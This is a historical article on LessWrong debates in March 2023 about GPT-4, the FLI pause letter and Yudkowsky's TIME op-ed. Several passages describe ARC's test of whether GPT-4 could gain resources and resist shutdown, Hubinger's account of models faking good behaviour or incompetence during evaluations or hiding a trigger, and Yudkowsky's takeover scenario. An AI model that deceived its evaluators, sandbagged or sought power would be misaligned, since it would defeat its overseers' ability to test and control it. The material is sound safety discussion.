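# LessWrong in March 2023: GPT-4, the pause letter and Yudkowsky's TIME op-ed

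## LessWrong and its reaction to GPT-4

LessWrong is a public web forum about how to reason well and, increasingly, about artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, started it in 2009 with a long series of his own essays. Lightcone Infrastructure, a small nonprofit team, now runs the site.

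Anyone can register and write posts or comments on LessWrong. Other users vote on them, and the total is the item's karma, or score. Votes from users with a lot of karma count for more. To discuss something published elsewhere on the web, users put up a linkpost, a short post that links to it and collects the comments. The surviving karma scores from March 2023 come from copies of the site saved later, after more votes had come in. A post from 13 March has 256 points in one copy and 267 in another, so small differences in score mean little.

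On LessWrong, alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Extinction risk here means the chance that advanced AI kills everyone. Yudkowsky had long put that chance very high, and other users' estimates ranged from small to as high as his.

The month's main events, by the forum's clock (UTC):

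- 14 March: OpenAI releases GPT-4, and a user called nz posts the link at 17:02.
- 15 March: Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, argues that safety tests should check how well developers understand a model.
- 16 March: Matthew Barnett concedes a bet against rapid AI progress.
- 19 March: Beth Barnes describes on the forum the safety tests that her team ran on GPT-4.
- 23 March: A user links to a Microsoft paper that reports "sparks" of AGI in the model.
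- 29 March: Users link to an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training stronger models and, that evening, to Yudkowsky's TIME article asking for an indefinite worldwide shutdown.

### What OpenAI released and what it withheld

GPT-4 succeeded the GPT-3.5 models behind OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. Like them, it is a language model that OpenAI first trained to predict the next piece of a text and then trained further on people's ratings of its answers, a step called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It accepts both images and text and replies in text. At launch, OpenAI offered only text input, to paying ChatGPT subscribers and to developers admitted from a waiting list. Microsoft confirmed that its Bing chatbot had been running on GPT-4 all along, so some forum users had already used the model for weeks.

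OpenAI wrote in its announcement that GPT-4 showed human-level performance on various professional and academic benchmarks and that the company had spent six months aligning the model (excerpted that day on the blog of the programmer Willison, 2023). In *GPT-4: What we (I) know about it*, posted the next day, the forum user Robert_AIZI (2023) listed scores of 1410 out of 1600 on the SAT, the American college entrance test, and 4 or 5 out of 5 on many Advanced Placement school exams. GPT-4 got a 2 on both English exams. Its rating on Codeforces, a programming contest site, was 392, in the bottom 5% of contestants.

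OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size and architecture, the hardware and compute used to train it, the make-up of the training data and the training method, giving competition and safety as the reasons. Clark (2023), a co-founder of the rival lab Anthropic, could say only that GPT-4 was bigger than its predecessor and had more training data, in his newsletter *Import AI 321*. He also expected a "capability overhang", meaning abilities that nobody had discovered when the model came out.

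Users tried to work some of it out in the main discussion, nz's linkpost *GPT-4*, which has about 150 points and 150 comments. One started from an investment bank's note that put about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips in OpenAI's supercomputer. Assuming 300 trillion operations a second per chip, half of that speed in practice, and 90 days of training, the sum is

25,000 × (3 × 10¹⁴) × 0.5 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations,

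or roughly 100 times what GPT-3 had taken. Another user thought the training had probably lasted six months or more, which would at least double the figure. A third doubted that guesses like these would help a competitor much. A company about to spend a billion dollars needs the exact formulas and the negative results, and a plausible inference from the list of contributors won't do.

### How big a step was it?

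Users mostly agreed that GPT-4 was better than anything they had used. They disagreed about whether it was better than they should have expected.

The standout result in *GPT-4* was a score of 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, with only a few worked examples in the prompt. The previous best score by the same method was 70.7%, and a user recalled predictions of around 80%. But a user who had tried Bing found the improvement over GPT-3 smaller than GPT-3's improvement over GPT-2. Someone replied that this was unsurprising, since GPT-3 was about 100 times the size of GPT-2 and GPT-4 was probably only about ten times the size of GPT-3.

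The same disagreement came up under Robert_AIZI's summary. Robert_AIZI had written that progress was continuing without slowing, and a user called hold_my_fish pointed out that GPT-2 came in 2019, GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023. If the last step was about as big as the one before it and took three years instead of one, progress had run at about a third of its former speed. The weak point in this argument is the assumption that the two steps were about equal, as hold_my_fish more or less granted. GPT-3.5 had scored at the 10th percentile on the US bar exam and GPT-4 at the 90th, so anyone who cared about that exam could fairly see an acceleration. Robert_AIZI then made the weaker claim that progress had not hit a wall, and admitted that the original claim rested on a feeling about how many years remained before AGI.

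The user gwern, who had followed the scaling of language models for years, was puzzled for a different reason. To gwern, GPT-4 looked like the obvious sequel that someone might have predicted in May 2020, not like three years of work by researchers that good. Either the missing details included a major advance, gwern guessed, or OpenAI had put a lot of effort into an approach that failed. Other users suggested that the delay came from the pandemic and the time it took to build a new supercomputer and a paid service.

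People who got early access ran their own informal tests. A little over two hours after nz's post, the AI researcher Andrew Critch reported that GPT-4 could write a quine, a program that prints its own source code. Another user found that it could mostly handle Morse code, which GPT-3 had been hopeless at. Reports of its chess ability conflicted. One user judged it a weak to middling club player after one full game, another lost to it by checkmate, and a third saw it lose track of the board. Some of the difference probably came from the prompts, since the first player made the model repeat every earlier move before choosing the next.

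A graph in OpenAI's report worried some users more than any of the scores. Before RLHF the model was well calibrated, so answers to which it gave 80% probability were right about 80% of the time. After RLHF its calibration was worse. One user guessed that RLHF was unintentionally training the model to lie. Paul Christiano, a researcher who had helped develop RLHF, replied that there was a more ordinary explanation. The model's probabilities had originally described which text was likely to come next, but after RLHF they described what to say. Someone who thinks A is 80% likely and B 20% likely should answer A every time, not 80% of the time. That explains most of the effect, and the user who had raised the concern was partly persuaded. Another user still thought it a loss that the training no longer directly rewarded accurate probabilities.

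The boldest claim about GPT-4's abilities came from outside the forum, in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research. The paper described experiments with an early version of the model and argued that it could reasonably count as an early, incomplete AGI. In *ChatGPT Can't Plan. This Matters*, Newport later recounted a talk at MIT in which Bubeck explained that he meant solving problems, thinking abstractly and comprehending complex ideas. The claim depends heavily on that definition. GPT-4 did not meet the stricter one, matching people at most intellectual tasks, because it ranked near the bottom of the Codeforces table. Microsoft was also OpenAI's largest backer. The LessWrong linkpost to the paper has 68 points and 23 comments, well below the totals for the release thread.

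### How earlier forecasts fared

Forum users like to put numbers on their beliefs, and they had made many predictions about GPT-4 before its release. Many of these were on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. *How well did Manifold predict GPT-4?* (Chee, 2023), a review by one of the site's employees, gives a mixed account. In late 2022, traders were optimistic about an early release. They lost confidence in the new year and regained it on 9 March, after a Microsoft executive in Germany mentioned that the launch was imminent. Their market on whether Bing already ran on GPT-4 stayed around 50–60%, although it did. Chee had also met two people who claimed to be trading on inside information, one of whom lost heavily when the launch slipped.

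The site's biggest miss was about a probability puzzle. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks a door, a game-show host who knows where the car is opens another door to show a goat, and the contestant does better to switch. In the "Monty Fall" version, the host opens the other door by accident. If the contestant's first door hides the car (probability 1/3), the accidental opening always shows a goat. If it doesn't (2/3), the opening shows a goat half the time. The two ways of seeing a goat are therefore equally likely (1/3 and 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3), so switching gains nothing. Traders grew steadily more confident that GPT-4 would get this right, partly because Bing had done so in its "precise" mode, but GPT-4 failed repeatedly. One commenter then found that if you asked the model whether it was sure, its second answer was right every time.

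Predictions of what GPT-4 would fail at did not do obviously better. In August 2022 a user started the thread *What's the Least Impressive Thing GPT-4 Won't be Able to Do*. Answers included 90% confidence that it would play an unfamiliar board game worse than a human beginner, 65% that it could not reverse short strings of text, and 95% that it would be unable to contribute to the core thinking in AI programming. Few of these came with a test that anyone could run on release day. One user did return with a new failure, in which GPT-4 was given the letters of "Croatia" and offered "carotid", which contains a d. But GPT-4 could handle Morse code, which nostalgebraist had described before the release, in *gpt-4 prediction: it won't be very useful*, as something no GPT model could do and had been tempted to enter in the thread. In the companion thread, *What's the Most Impressive Thing That GPT-4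 Could Plausibly Do*, a user had given only a 10–20% chance to a model that could tutor passably in most subjects, which looks too low after the exam results.

Barnett's bet had much more careful terms. In April 2022 a forum post had put more than 30% on the world being three to seven years from extremely dangerous AI. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, thought this strongly overstated and offered to stake up to $1,000 that no more than one of seven things would happen in time:

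- a model scores above 80% on every subject in MMLU;
- a lab spends more than 10³⁰ operations, or $1 billion worth of hardware, on training one model;
- a model scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator;
- a model solves over 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt;
- an AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad;
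- a robot reliably washes and stacks dishes at about human speed;
- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

The odds were even for a deadline of 1 January 2026. For 2030 they were 3:1 in the offerers' favour, so a taker risked $3,000 to win $1,000 and needed to be more than 75% sure of winning. Critics objected at once that a person could believe the original 30% claim and still reasonably refuse the bet, and that winnings are worth little to someone who expects a catastrophe. Barnett replied that the seven events fell well short of AGI, so anyone who thought AGI might be close should find them likely. Two people took the bet.

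Barnett conceded the bet on 16 March 2023, two days after GPT-4 came out and nearly three years before the first deadline, although he had not technically lost. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but Barnett doubted that it had reached 80% on all 57 subjects. One of the winners accepted the money but reserved the right to return it if the world turned out unexpectedly well. Tamay Besiroglu did not concede until December.

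Barnett's concession is better evidence about the year before GPT-4 than about GPT-4 itself, because he had already moved towards shorter timelines in *Updating my AI timelines*, in December 2022. He had also come to think the milestones were badly chosen, since random guessing earns 25% on MMLU and the trend on that benchmark was already steep. A user who later reviewed the list found that AI systems had met all the benchmark and mathematics conditions, but not the dishwashing robot or Tesla conditions.

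### The Alignment Research Center's test

Before the launch, OpenAI had let the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded, test whether GPT-4 might try to seize power on its own, rather than help a person do harm. Barnes, who led ARC's evaluation team, said in *Crash Testing GPT-4*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk, that AI systems may one day be very dangerous and that someone should check them before they get access to the internet. Barnes wrote in *More information about the dangerous capability evaluations we did with GPT-4 and Claude* that the team did not think current systems were capable enough to pose such risks, but wanted to be watching when that changed.

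The researchers gave the model tools for acting on a computer and the goal of gaining resources and becoming hard to shut down. They asked it for plans, judged whether the plans could work, and then took it through the separate steps while a person supervised, ready to intervene. OpenAI reported that the versions ARC tested were ineffective at the whole task of keeping themselves running and spreading without human help.

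That result has serious limits, which OpenAI published alongside it. ARC could not train the model further on the task (fine-tune it), which might have brought out abilities that prompting alone did not. It also did not have the final version, which could handle longer texts and solved some problems better. OpenAI acknowledged that weaknesses in these areas were among the things that had limited the earlier versions. In *GPT-4*, one user thought the lack of fine-tuning substantially undercut the test. A commenter familiar with the team's work agreed that the evaluations did not yet give convincing evidence about dangerous capabilities, and thought it best to treat them as practice for institutions that would need the skill later, which seems the fairest reading.

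Other users objected to running the test at all. They compared it to giving a new virus the means to spread in order to see whether it would, and asked why ARC had not used a machine cut off from the internet. Defenders replied that far less careful people at OpenAI and its business customers had already been using GPT-4, that an ARC employee relayed the model's messages to outsiders, and that OpenAI was about to release the model to everybody. One defender put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at around 80% and the chance of ARC's tests causing one at far below 1%. The defenders had the stronger argument for GPT-4, but it gets weaker with a model that could persuade its supervisor to cooperate, and the critics were mostly worried about the precedent.

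ARC published its own notice, *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (METR, 2023), on 17 March. Its evaluation team has since become a separate organisation, METR.

In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, Hubinger welcomed tests like ARC's as a way to measure what a model can do, but doubted that they could ever show what it is trying to do. A model with bad aims and enough skill could notice the test and behave well until it was over. Detecting such a model might be harder than building an aligned one. Capabilities are easier to evaluate, as he argued at more length in *When can we trust model evaluations?*, because a model that evaluators fine-tune hard on a task can keep faking incompetence only by somehow resisting the training.

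Hubinger proposed that evaluators also examine the developers' understanding of their model, asking why they believe they know what it will do and whether their reasons are sound. The required understanding would rise with the model's measured capabilities. The proposal identifies a real gap in behavioural testing but leaves open the hardest part of filling it, which is how to grade understanding. Developers could be asked to predict the model's behaviour in new situations, but he saw no reason why success on ordinary cases should carry over to cases where the model would misbehave. A model might misbehave only on seeing a signal that no tester can produce, such as the factors of a number too large for anyone to factor.

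### Did the release feed a race?

The user who criticized OpenAI most harshly on the forum granted that GPT-4 was impressive and probably useful. This user saw two races, one among the labs and one between AI capability and alignment research, and thought OpenAI was the main force behind the first. In this user's view, OpenAI was only slightly ahead of its rivals but was pushing hardest to turn models into products. The user thought alignment researchers had only had systems worth experimenting on since about GPT-3, and that they might succeed if they had a few years without bigger models but probably would not at the current pace.

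Critics also drew on OpenAI's own safety document, which said that racing could erode safety standards and that the company had hired forecasters to study the effect of the launch. The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months and launching more quietly would each reduce how much the launch accelerated the race. A user in *GPT-4* noticed that OpenAI explained why it had given up on a quiet launch (ChatGPT's had not stayed quiet) but not why it did not wait. The same user softened the criticism on learning that GPT-4 had finished its main training in August 2022 and that OpenAI had spent the months since then testing and adjusting it. It is unclear how much of that delay was due to worry about a race, since OpenAI could have described a wait of any length as safety work.

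Plenty of users were less alarmed. Many liked OpenAI's secrecy. Commenting on Robert_AIZI's summary, TinkerBird called it a step towards no longer letting just anyone build on OpenAI's research, though others expected the details to leak within weeks or months. Igor Ivanov hoped that the speed of events would draw all sorts of people to the alignment problem. In the comments on *AI #4*, a weekly roundup by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, one user argued that alignment was looking easier. The user took experiments that built human preferences into a model from the start of training as a sign that developers could align a system before making it capable, so that it would never be in a position to fake good behaviour.

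If that last user is right, a race does much less harm than the critics feared, and much of the disagreement over OpenAI's conduct depends on how hard alignment is. Hardly anyone claimed that GPT-4 itself was the danger. The user who had accused OpenAI of driving the race said it was not, and hoped that the company would at least slow down after GPT-4. The pause letter, published two weeks later, used the same threshold, calling for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

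## The six-month pause letter and why users split over signing it

The pause letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has worked on large-scale risks from technology since 2014. Its staff wrote the text after consulting AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. On 29 March, Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture.

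Many LessWrong users wanted AI development to slow down but criticized the letter harshly. One reader who liked the letter called the LessWrong comments brutal.

### The text and the Institute's clarifications

The requests in the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) are these:

- All AI labs should immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, for at least six months.
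- The pause should be public and verifiable and should include all key actors.
- If the labs cannot arrange this quickly, governments should impose a moratorium.
- During the pause, labs and independent experts should write shared safety protocols, audited by outsiders, under which systems are "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".
- Developers should also help policymakers set up AI regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for AI output, liability for harm and public funding for safety research.

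These requests rest on a general rule that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. The signatories quoted OpenAI's remark that labs might at some point need independent review before training new systems, and said that point had come. A footnote supports the "reasonable doubt" standard with an international principle that AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk". That is a much weaker test, since a risk can be reasonable to take even when there is plenty of doubt about safety.

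Two days later the Future of Life Institute published *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which said the pause would not affect AI research in general or products already on the market. A forum user had complained that nobody outside OpenAI could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT-4". The Institute suggested using the total computation in a training run as a proxy and pausing runs above some threshold, but gave no number. It also conceded that the governance work would take longer than six months. As a precedent it cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them.

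### The false signatures

The signatures caused trouble at once because the Institute at first published names without checking them. The list briefly included Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who said on Twitter that he had not signed, and Xi Jinping of the "Poeple's Republic of China". A user who had helped run an earlier petition explained that its two organisers had read every name before adding it. This delayed real signatures by an hour or two, but few fakes got through. Deleting fakes afterwards worked less well, since LeCun had heard about his entry before it was removed.

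The Institute said that someone had shared the letter on social media before the embargo ended, and that people had maliciously added names before it was ready. LessWrong's moderators had tried to respect the embargo. *The open letter*, a post that objected to the request for "loyal" AI as a demand for slaves, reported that a moderator had turned it back into a draft because of the embargo. The Institute then improved its checks, added an email check to the form, and vouched for the names at the top of the list. The leak may explain why the checks weren't ready, but it doesn't seem to explain why the form accepted names without them. The list now has 31,810 names.

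### Could anyone write such protocols?

One user doubted that any audit or protocol could prove future AI systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt, and worried that signing the letter would make it harder to say so later. If the labs paused, agreed on some protocols and declared the standard met, a signatory who objected that no such protocols existed would have to explain having signed a letter which implied that experts could find them in six months. Someone replied that the letter called for a pause of "at least" six months, so a person who thought no protocol would pass could read it as support for an indefinite pause. The first user admitted to having missed that.

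The reply is a correct reading of the text. But under that reading, a request that looks modest could become permanent, and this bothered even supporters. In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi was glad the letter existed but thought its burden of proof came close to a ban. Zvi would have asked only for certainty that developers could contain a new system and that it posed no existential risk, and wanted people who favoured a full halt to say so openly.

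The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked why the pause should last six months rather than six weeks or six years, and how anyone would know when to resume. Zvi answered that six weeks was too short to accomplish anything and that nobody could get the labs to agree to six years. He wanted robust checks that systems were nowhere near dangerous thresholds before work resumed, but his answer left open what those checks would be.

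### Would a pause make the race worse?

OpenAI seemed to be ahead in March 2023, and one user thought this was the safest arrangement available, because a clear leader can slow down later without being overtaken. The user argued that the letter in effect applied only to OpenAI, so its rivals would use the six months to catch up and the race would then continue without a clear leader. Someone answered that the labs were supposed to spend the pause on joint safety work. The first user replied that the letter didn't specify how much, so DeepMind could assign a couple of teams to the safety protocols and keep everyone else working on catching up.

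Users disagreed about whether the lead was real. The critic's evidence was that Google's chatbot, Bard, was weaker than GPT-3.5, and that four of the 22 people who wrote a recent DeepMind paper on language models had left for OpenAI within a year. Others replied that Google had published at least two models better than the one behind Bard and might lack the hardware to offer them to the public.

Zvi thought six months would hardly reduce OpenAI's lead, because the company could keep gathering data, refining GPT-4 and building products on it, and then train its successor with better methods. The Future of Life Institute also argued that six months was too short for others to catch up. Both arguments address the concern about rivals, but they also imply that the pause would barely slow progress. Zvi accepted this and valued the pause as practice, because he thought labs that had coordinated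 once would find it easier to do so again when the danger was closer.

A researcher who worked on AI risk had what looks like a more serious objection. The researcher expected labs that could not train larger models to put more effort into getting better results from the same amount of computation. That was the wrong kind of work to speed up, the researcher thought, because progress towards AGI depended mostly on new ideas for now and would depend on scale only later. Others doubted that language models would lead to AGI at all. Jessica Taylor, whom Zvi lists among the people who declined to sign, thought that language models distracted labs from AGI. People who expected AGI to come from simply making GPT-4 bigger did not have these reasons to refuse to sign.

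### Governments and foreign rivals

The user who had misread "at least" disliked the clause about a government moratorium even more. They thought it was an empty threat because the Institute couldn't make governments act. They also thought it would be bad if governments did act, because officials had handled Covid badly and almost none of them understood the arguments about extinction. In their view, an outsider could at least argue with the people who ran the labs. One reply mentioned that a few important people in the US government had taken a course on AI risk.

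Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum, a related site about how to do the most good, were more favourable to government action. Commenting on Stein-Perlman's *FLI open letter* (2023), the user JWS sympathised with the doubts about governments but could not see how things would turn out well with neither a public letter nor government action. JWS wondered whether British and American users had different attitudes to the state.

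In reply to similar complaints, Zvi said the letter was not a political proposal, because the idea was for the four or fewer companies able to train something stronger than GPT-4 to agree among themselves. That is a fair account of only the first step, since the letter explicitly calls for governments to step in if the companies fail.

Users argued longest and most angrily about enforcement abroad. Critics expected China and Russia to ignore a pause, or to promise one and keep training in secret, and compared stopping first to giving up nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Supporters replied that few organisations could do a training run of this size, which made 2023 an unusually good time to try, and that American export controls kept China from buying the best chips. They also argued that China's government, which values social stability, needed time to work out how to censor chatbots,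 as it had with its internet firewall. Other users warned against underestimating China, pointing to the large models that Chinese researchers had already trained.

In the discussion of Stein-Perlman's post, Geoffrey Miller, a signatory who had taught students in China online, used the comparison with nuclear weapons to criticize the United States instead. He said the country had justified both the atomic and the hydrogen bomb by the fear that an enemy would build one first, and had exaggerated how close its enemies were. He added that the United States, with 4% of the world's people, was now imposing the risk of AI on the other 96%.

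Much of the disagreement depended on whether winning the race to AGI was worth anything. If whoever builds AGI first loses control of it and everyone dies, no government gains by cheating on a pause, and the task is to convince governments of the danger. If the winner can control it, a cheat might gain a decisive advantage, so the pause's effectiveness depends on inspections. The letter called for a "verifiable" pause but didn't explain how to verify it.

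### Propaganda, jobs and extinction in one letter

The letter asks whether people should let machines spread propaganda, automate all jobs, replace humanity or take control of civilization. Several users thought these questions did not belong together, because propaganda depends mostly on how people use a model, while loss of control could begin during development. One critic considered whether each question applied to the next GPT, and argued that it would not take truck drivers' jobs and that, if it really might replace humanity, training it six months later would be no better.

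Zvi agreed that mixing the two kinds of risk was a flaw but was sure it was deliberate, since a pause in training was the one available step that could prepare for either. The Institute's own publicity fits that reading. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, listed bias, disinformation, autonomous weapons and environmental harm among the reasons for a pause, and said the key message was that society needs time to adapt. Another defender on LessWrong thought talking about nearer risks would reach more people and make extinction easier to discuss.

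Some of the most prominent critics of present-day AI also criticized the letter. Emily Bender is the first author of the first paper it cites, a warning about the harms of large language models, but she attacked the letter and objected to the Institute's focus on the far future. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan complained that it focused on speculative risks and neglected harms AI was already causing.

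### What does a signature mean?

The user who distrusted governments slept on it and still refused to sign. This user thought much of the letter was good and would have signed a narrower one asking only for a pause, but believed that signing a text meant standing behind its claims. Another commenter added that a person can support a policy without endorsing a flawed argument for it, and that insisting on good arguments is itself a form of support.

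Users who favored signing treated a signature more like a vote. One wrote that coordination is hard and time may be short, so it was worth backing an effort that was roughly right. Chris Leong, commenting on Stein-Perlman's post, thought it would be hard to get people to sign a better letter later. MaxRa replied there that people could also help without signing, by using the attention to suggest something better. Nate Soares, the head of Yudkowsky's institute, signed although he thought the letter did not go far enough. Yudkowsky refused because it asked for too little.

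Some signed to show that they were afraid. Under the LessWrong copy of Zvi's post, *On the FLI Open Letter*, someone who had helped with the letter hoped to create common knowledge that many people feared whatever came after GPT-4. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it too, so nobody who worries has to feel alone. A user in the discussion of Yudkowsky's op-ed planned to sign for the same reason. For this purpose, the number of credible names matters much more than the exact wording, which is why the fake signatures did real damage.

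*Mati's introduction to pausing giant AI experiments* invited a wider audience to sign the letter, but Mati later added that a six-month pause by a few labs alone would probably have done harm.

### A slower rate of growth instead

By 31 March the LessWrong user Cleo Nardo had proposed something quite different in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*. An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten. Instead of stopping for a fixed time, humanity would let the computation in the largest training runs grow by no more than 0.2 orders of magnitude a year until 2050. Nardo set the limit for 2022 at 10²⁴ operations, so the limit for year Y is

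10^(24 + 0.2 × (Y − 2022)) operations.

The cap grows by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or about 58%. It doubles about every 18 months and rises tenfold in five years. Training runs had been growing by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of 3.2. At that rate they would become 100,000 times larger in ten years, compared with 25 years under the cap.

GPT-4 was already far above the line. Nardo used an estimate of 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations for its training, close to the figure that users had worked out on release day. The base-10 logarithm of that estimate is about 25.447, and 2022 + (25.447 − 24) / 0.2 ≈ 2029.2, so under that limit OpenAI could not have released GPT-4 until spring 2029.

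Nardo called this a target, like the 2°C limit in the Paris climate agreement, and deliberately left out the policy for reaching it and the reasons for wanting it. People could then support it for different reasons, which avoided much of the trouble over the letter's wording. The proposed measure also addressed the worry that labs would switch to more efficient methods. If an invention let a model reach the same test score with a tenth of the computation, a model that used it would count as ten times larger. Someone would still have to measure such gains, and users suggested tracking a basket of benchmarks, much as economists track prices to measure inflation.

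One commenter feared an overhang, a build-up of unused computing power that would let a cheater leap ahead, and wanted the cap to rise slightly faster than hardware improved. Another pointed out that the proposed cap already did, since Moore's law doubles the number of transistors on a chip only every two years. A harder objection to answer came from a user who thought the plan would fail because of its starting point, since every company without a GPT-4 would have to accept second-class status until 2029. Nardo replied that a cap starting on the day of the negotiations would reward delay, and that nuclear non-proliferation had worked although some countries kept their weapons. The critic answered that those countries could threaten the others, while OpenAI could not.

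### What followed

No industry-wide pause took place in 2023. Work on standards and regulation picked up while the labs kept training. In mid-April, Will Aldred shared a report in the discussion of Stein-Perlman's post that Musk had registered a new company, X.AI, on 9 March and had secured thousands of processors to compete with OpenAI. The report supports users' earlier suspicion that some signatories wanted time to catch up, but it is not evidence against academics such as Bengio and Russell.

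In October 2025, the Institute called instead for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. *AISN #65*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, reported that more than 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel laureates and political figures from both left and right. The Future of Life Institute has since counted 134,015 signatures. The statement has no six-month time limit and doesn't compare systems with a particular model. It sets conditions for resuming development but doesn't say who would judge whether they had been met.

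In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked for a way to make sure that slowing down would be possible, according to a 1 August report in the newsletter that Akhil had written in 2023. The 2023 signatories had wanted labs to stop at once.

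## Yudkowsky's call for a shutdown and the arguments over it

Yudkowsky explained in TIME, on the day the pause letter came out, why he had not signed it. He thought a six-month pause was better than none, and he respected the people who had signed. But the letter was about AI that competes with people, and he was worried about AI much smarter than people. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody knows how to make a superhuman AI care about people or any other sentient life. It may be possible in principle, but current systems are huge arrays of numbers that nobody can interpret, and a lab could cross the dangerous threshold without noticing.
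2. An AI that doesn't care about people will use their atoms for something else, and they will be unable to stop it. It wouldn't have to stay inside computers, because some laboratories make proteins to order from DNA sequences that customers email to them.
3. The first failure therefore kills everyone. Engineers in other fields learn from their mistakes, but here nobody would be left to learn.
4. A solution could take 30 years or more. AI needed over 60 years to get from the first proposals to its abilities in 2023, and making superhuman AI safe could easily take at least half as long.
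5. Six months is far too little, so work on larger models has to stop indefinitely.

The fourth step is the least certain, since the time one problem took is weak evidence about another, but the conclusion holds for any figure well above six months. The first step matters much more. Saying that nobody knows how to make an AI care about people is different from saying that developers who try with existing methods will almost certainly fail, though Yudkowsky believed both. He added that OpenAI planned to have a future AI work out alignment, which he thought should make any sensible person panic, and that DeepMind had no plan.

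### The policy and the airstrike

Yudkowsky asked for these measures:

- an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces;
- the closure of all the large computer clusters that train the most powerful models;
- a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, which would fall over the years as training methods became more efficient;
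- tracking of every graphics processor (GPU) sold, since these are the chips that AI training depends on;
- international agreements to stop the banned work from moving abroad, with a willingness to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike.

Yudkowsky would have liked to exempt AI that solved only biology problems and was not trained on internet text, but he was ready to drop the exemption if it complicated matters. His ceiling is much stricter than Nardo's target, which would have let the largest training runs keep growing.

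In the most controversial passage, Yudkowsky wrote that diplomats should openly rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of one to reduce the risk from large training runs. This ranking follows from his estimate of the danger. If, for example, a rogue data center had a 90% chance of killing all 8 billion people, and bombing it had a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war that killed half of them, the expected deaths would be 7.2 billion without the strike and 0.4 billion with it. If the data center had only a 1% chance of killing everyone, expected deaths without the strike would fall to 80 million, and the strike would be the worse choice. Readers who don't roughly share his estimate therefore have little reason to accept the ranking.

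One LessWrong user thought people were wrongly treating nuclear war as a reset button for AI risk. The user expected history to continue after such a war with worse prospects for humanity, especially if concern about alignment had caused the war.

Some critics accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence. He answered in two notes, which accompany the copy of the op-ed on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the first, dated 30 March, he argued that all law ultimately rests on force, since people who defy it go to jail, and that honest advocates should acknowledge the force their proposals would require. But he distinguished lawful force from private violence. For instance, he thought some zoning laws were wrong but still opposed shooting the city councillor who enforced them.

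In the second note, a day later, Yudkowsky denied that he had proposed nuclear strikes. He wanted states to be willing to bomb a data center even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation, and he supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He also wanted states to announce this policy well in advance, because a country that expected its opponents to back down might build the data center and start a war that nobody wanted.

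A LessWrong commenter who had called the op-ed a call for violence withdrew the charge after others objected. A user of the Effective Altruism Forum made the narrower and stronger criticism that Yudkowsky would have states attack countries that never signed the agreement, which goes well beyond enforcing a treaty. Yudkowsky accepted that this would be extraordinary, but he cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, as a precedent and argued that a plan that needed every country's consent could not work. He did not expect governments to adopt his own plan either, and he expected everyone to die.

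### Pope's case against near-certain doom

Yudkowsky had told the podcast Bankless that AI was almost certain to end humanity. Eight days before the op-ed, the alignment researcher Quintin Pope (2023) published *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, which went through the interview claim by claim. It was the best-known technical reply to Yudkowsky that month. Pope put the chance of doom at around 5%.

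Much of the dispute was about evolution. Yudkowsky often argues that natural selection shaped people only to pass on their genes, yet they ended up wanting other things, such as ice cream. Training an AI towards one goal could likewise produce an AI that wants something else. Pope answered that evolution acts on the genome, which determines how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding, and so affects what a person learns only indirectly. AI training acts directly on what the system learns by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that store it. Pope compared the weights to the connections between brain cells, and the training code to the genome.

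On this view, ice cream is a poor example of training gone wrong. People want more ice cream because they have eaten it and found it rewarding, which is how reward normally works. Nobody alive today finished training on gazelle meat before first encountering ice cream. Pope concluded that developers shouldn't reward an AI for bad actions. He granted that this could be hard, because the reward often comes from another learned model that nobody fully understands.

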